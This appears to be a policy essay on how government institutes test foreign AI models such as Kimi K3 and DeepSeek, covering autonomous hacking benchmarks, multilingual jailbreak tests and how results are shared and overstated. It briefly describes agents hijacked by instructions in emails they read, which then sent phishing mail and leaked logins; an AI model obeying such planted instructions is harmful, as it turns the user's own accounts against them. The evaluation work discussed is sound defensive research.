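In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results a week after its release. They ran only a few cyber tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted. The 76% figure below comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
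| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely. One success in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were 0.3%, about one in forty sets of ten attempts would still include at least one success, and if it were 45%, about one in forty would include no more than one.

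The difference matters to anyone defending a network, because an attacker can try again. For a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need four attempts at the top of that range, 22 if the true rate is 10%, and about 770 at the bottom. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the early failures.)

The evidence that K3 is worse than the best American models is stronger. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap as wide as one success in ten against seven in ten only about 2% of the time. The average number of steps also suggests that K3 is worse. The interval for seven successes in ten, roughly 35% to 93%, overlaps with K3's, but models with overlapping intervals can still differ in ability.

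One success is also enough to prove that K3 can do it. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, if someone directs it and gives it a way in. They added that The Last Ones has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through the network.

A joint report has a diplomatic advantage because Moonshot can't dismiss it as the work of one rival government, but two separate reports are a better check on the facts. If The Last Ones has a fault, both governments have signed a result that includes it, whereas the separate tests of GLM-5.2 gave each institute a chance to catch the other's mistakes.

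The report also leaves out where K3 was running. Moonshot hadn't published the weights when the first results appeared on 23 July, so the institutes may have used a hosted service. In that case Moonshot or a partner might have been able to read the test prompts. NIST's website shows an update dated 12 August but doesn't list the changes.

### The International Network's joint tests

Most institutes will never write a report with the US government, but the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already test together. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Neither China nor Taiwan is a member.

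In its first exercise, a trial run that same month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore, Japan and the UK then led a second exercise on languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes introduced it at a meeting in Paris, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

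Both the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the grading varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. An institute that machine-translates an English test into Korean, for example, could therefore ask questions that sound odd and also grade the answers wrongly. The participants recommended adapting translations to the local culture and giving human reviewers clearer instructions.

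The third exercise, in July 2025, was on AI agents. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants mostly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently rather than rank the models, so nobody should quote the scores as a ranking.

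The United States founded the Network but was not among the participants in the second and third exercises. That is a pity, because the US government publishes assessments of Chinese models in several languages and could have contributed a lot, and perhaps learned from the other participants.

#### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a list of practices they agreed on, and in July, after a meeting in Seoul, they published a guide. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats how to mark answers and how to prompt models as separate decisions, though testers tend to treat them as one. Institutes should always mark answers the same way for every model, but they needn't always give every model the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one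 model may make another look incompetent.

Whether to use the same prompt for every model or adapt it to each one depends on the purpose of the test. A ministry that plans to use one standard prompt for whichever model it buys should test every model with that prompt. An institute that wants to know the most harm a criminal could do with a model should adapt the prompt to each model until the score stops rising, and record every change. UK AISI did little of this adaptation for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly.

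The guide also tells testers to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. It leaves open whether cheaper, cut-down versions of a test count as good practice. This is unfortunate for the smaller institutes, which often can't afford the full versions.

### Other assessments in Asia

Several bodies outside the Network's exercises have assessed foreign models too, usually for reasons closer to home.

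In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, published the results of an inspection of five Chinese chatbot apps, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. The bureau checked each app for 15 signs of poor security, such as excessive permissions and sending data to third parties, and found between 8 and 11 in each. It also found that the models repeated Beijing's positions on Taiwan. The security checks covered the apps, so they are of little use to a ministry that hosts the weights itself. The bureau didn't include an American app for comparison, so readers can't tell how many of the 15 signs are normal for chatbots.

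South Korea's National Intelligence Service reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek gave Korea as the origin of kimchi when asked in Korean, but China when asked in Chinese. CAISI's tests in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic would probably not have found this discrepancy.

Singapore has used similar local knowledge to test American models. Its media and technology regulator had people from nine Asian countries test four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. Japan's institute has helped lead the Network's exercises and published guides for testers.

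In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of Chinese and American models in July 2025. It covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception and several kinds of loss of control. The laboratory sorted the models by "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk, and found that none had crossed a red line. An official in Tokyo could usefully compare that report with an American one on the same models, using the underlying scores because the overall verdict depends on where the laboratory drew its lines.

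### Accepting another institute's results

Chemical regulators have already solved a similar problem. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted each other's laboratory data on chemical safety, provided that the laboratory followed agreed methods and inspectors had checked it. This avoids a great deal of duplicated testing, and each government still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe.

AI institutes could do the same by accepting the data and drawing their own conclusions. They aren't ready for a formal arrangement, because the Network's guide doesn't cover safeguards or agents in any depth, and nobody inspects the institutes. An informal version seems workable now for some kinds of result:

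- **Capability tests on downloaded weights** travel best. If both institutes have the identical file, the Korean institute can accept a British hacking score once it has seen the full records and settings.
- **Safeguard and political tests** need repeating in the country's own languages.
- **Tests of a hosted service** go stale whenever the company changes the model, so an institute should rerun at least a few of them before relying on the rest.

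A partial rerun takes few resources, but it catches only large errors if the institute compares only the overall scores. Suppose a partner reports a success rate of 40% and a rerun of 50 tasks gives 20 successes. The 95% interval for the rerun is about 26% to 55%, so the partner's figure could be off by ten points without anyone noticing. Comparing the results task by task is more sensitive because both sets then cover the same tasks.

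#### Reasons not to share

The security objection is valid for some material. A full record of successful jailbreaks shows people how to misuse the model, and a set of weapons questions with correct answers is dangerous on its own.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's industry department (ISED) for a series by Network members, distinguishes three audiences for evaluation findings. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as other members of the Network, could receive jailbreak methods through secure channels. The developer may need the details of every weakness to fix it.

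The commercial objection is harder to answer. A company that gives an institute access to an unreleased model will usually insist on secrecy, and might withhold the next model if the institute passed the results to other governments. A sensible institute would ask for permission to share results when it negotiates access, because the company has little reason to agree afterwards. Open-weight models don't have this problem, so they are the obvious place to start sharing results.

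An institute's work may also reflect its own government's interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and wants the Network's practices to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members have interests too, even if they state them less openly. Foreign readers needn't discard CAISI's measurements for this reason. CAISI published GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking, even though it didn't make any American company look good. But the choice of which models to test and which findings to put in the summary deserves more suspicion than the measurements themselves.

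### What became of the 2025 DeepSeek report

In its first report on DeepSeek, CAISI called its results preliminary. MeriTalk quoted its warnings that the measurements had "methodological limitations" and that its inclusion of models did not "assert their superiority over any other model".

Commerce Secretary Lutnick left out these reservations. In NIST's announcement, he said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and warned against relying on foreign AI. "Trailing far behind" is a fair summary of part of the evidence, since CAISI found large gaps in security and on software and hacking tasks. But the warning about foreign AI in general goes beyond the evidence, because the only foreign models in the report were DeepSeek's.

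Others also applied the findings too broadly. Divyansh Kaushik, of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that "PRC models are easier to subvert", although the report covered only DeepSeek's models. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. His bill targets the company the report evaluated, but banning the app would need different evidence from banning the weights.

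MeriTalk also misreported two of NIST's numbers. NIST wrote that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If the American model costs 65 cents where DeepSeek costs a dollar, DeepSeek costs 54% more. MeriTalk also reported that DeepSeek was 20% worse at solving tasks, but NIST gave that gap only for software and hacking tasks.

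#### The critics' charges

The angriest reply, Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford builds and releases models with their refusals removed, and says so at the end of the essay. Some of the charges are much stronger than others.

The criticism that CAISI's evaluation confused the app with the weights has some merit. NIST's announcement listed the rise in downloads alongside risks to national security, but downloading the weights sends no data to China. Hartford invites readers to check by running the weights at home and watching the network, where they will see no traffic. However, this doesn't address the finding on hijacking. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over login details. An agent with access to a ministry's email could do the same from the ministry's own servers, because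 the attacker's instructions arrive in the emails it reads.

**It found no backdoors.** True, but NIST's announcement didn't claim to have found any. Hartford was mostly answering the panic online.

The evaluation compared DeepSeek with at least one other open model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the criticism that it included none is wrong. A better criticism is that the announcement gives no separate security results for gpt-oss. Those results would help show how much of DeepSeek's weakness is specific to DeepSeek and how much is common to open models. Hartford says gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, but gives no test results.

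CAISI used some private benchmarks along with public ones. ISED recommends holding back a large share of any test set to keep developers from training on it, so secrecy by itself isn't a fault. But outsiders have to trust CAISI's account of what the private tests contain. Letting another institute run them would address most of this concern without making them public.

It gave no method for the claim about cost. Hartford thought the claim was about the price per token, but NIST had compared the cost of reaching similar performance on 13 benchmarks.

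### The eight months and the price

The later report on DeepSeek V4 Pro drew more careful criticism. In the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) argued that three of CAISI's nine benchmarks accounted for most of the eight-month lag. These were the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, the private programming test PortBench, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

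The numbers published by CAISI bear this out. Compare V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, which was about two months older:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimate) | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
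| SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | +5 |

Without the top three rows, V4 Pro would look about as good as Opus 4.6, which is what DeepSeek had claimed. The top row, ARC-AGI-2, apparently counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together, because CAISI weighted five subjects equally and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in its table.

The eight-month figure may still be right. Every good model now scores close to full marks on most of the tests where V4 Pro drew level, so those tests can't separate the models. CAISI describes only ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench as having questions held out from developers, so their results are the least likely to reflect memorised answers. The estimated score for CTF-Archive-Diamond is weaker evidence. The unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2 seems harmless here, since CAISI scored every model the same way.

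Brand and Lambert point instead to an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which the gap has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1. They also object to CAISI's simple agent software, because developers train their models to work in more elaborate tools such as Claude Code. The Network's guide partly supports this objection, since it recommends that testers who want a model's best performance create the right conditions for it. Better tools would presumably help the American models as well, so their effect on the gap is hard to predict. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

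An official who needs a single estimate for spring 2026 could fairly safely say "three to eight months, depending on the test."

The cost of V4 Pro caused less argument, but it is an even better example of how much a comparison depends on the other model. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. UK AISI compared it with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

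Both findings can be right. CAISI deliberately chose GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, while UK AISI chose Opus, which matched V4 Pro at hacking and happened to be expensive. A finance ministry should look at the CAISI comparison first, since it wouldn't pay for Opus to do work that GPT-5.4 mini could do.

The prices also differed. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with V4 Pro. The same number of tokens would cost $1.45 at the lowest price CAISI had listed in May, which was for input the service had already stored, so UK AISI must have used a lower rate. UK AISI also noted that it hadn't bought the computing from DeepSeek.

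### What a credible report should state

ISED's minimum is a good start. It covers the purpose of the test, the method, the model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. The disputes over GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek suggest more specific additions.

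| Cause of confusion | What to state |
|---|---|
| "Four months" and "seven months" for the same model | The reference model and its release date, separately for each kind of task |
| One success in ten attempts | The number of attempts and the confidence interval, next to the score |
| A few benchmarks that decide the result | The weight of each benchmark, and the result without the most influential ones |
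| "45 times cheaper" and "41% more expensive" | Why the testers chose the comparison model, and the date of the prices |
| Private tests that outsiders can't check | How the testers made them, some sample questions, and any other institute that has run them |
| A hosted model tested before its weights are public | Who ran the computers and could read the prompts |
| A warning about "foreign AI" based on one company | Which models the finding covers, and which ones the institute didn't test |
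| Silent updates | A dated list of changes |

The institute should also send the developer a draft of the results and publish its reply, or note that it didn't reply. Z.ai might have pointed out a wrong setting in the evaluation. A reader in Jakarta who trusts neither the US nor the Chinese government would also want to see the developer's response.

None of this helps if a minister's press release is the only part anyone reads. The institute can't stop a politician from exaggerating, but it can write a summary short enough to quote. For Kimi K3, it might have read:

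"We gave Kimi K3 ten attempts to attack a practice network with no human defenders, and it succeeded once. Its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best American models, tested without their outer safeguards, succeeded six or seven times. We did not test Kimi K3's political answers or how Moonshot handles users' data, and these results do not apply to other Chinese models."

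The technical staff should then check the minister's draft against that paragraph before it goes out. If the minister wants to warn people about all foreign AI, the staff can at least ask which other foreign models the government has tested.
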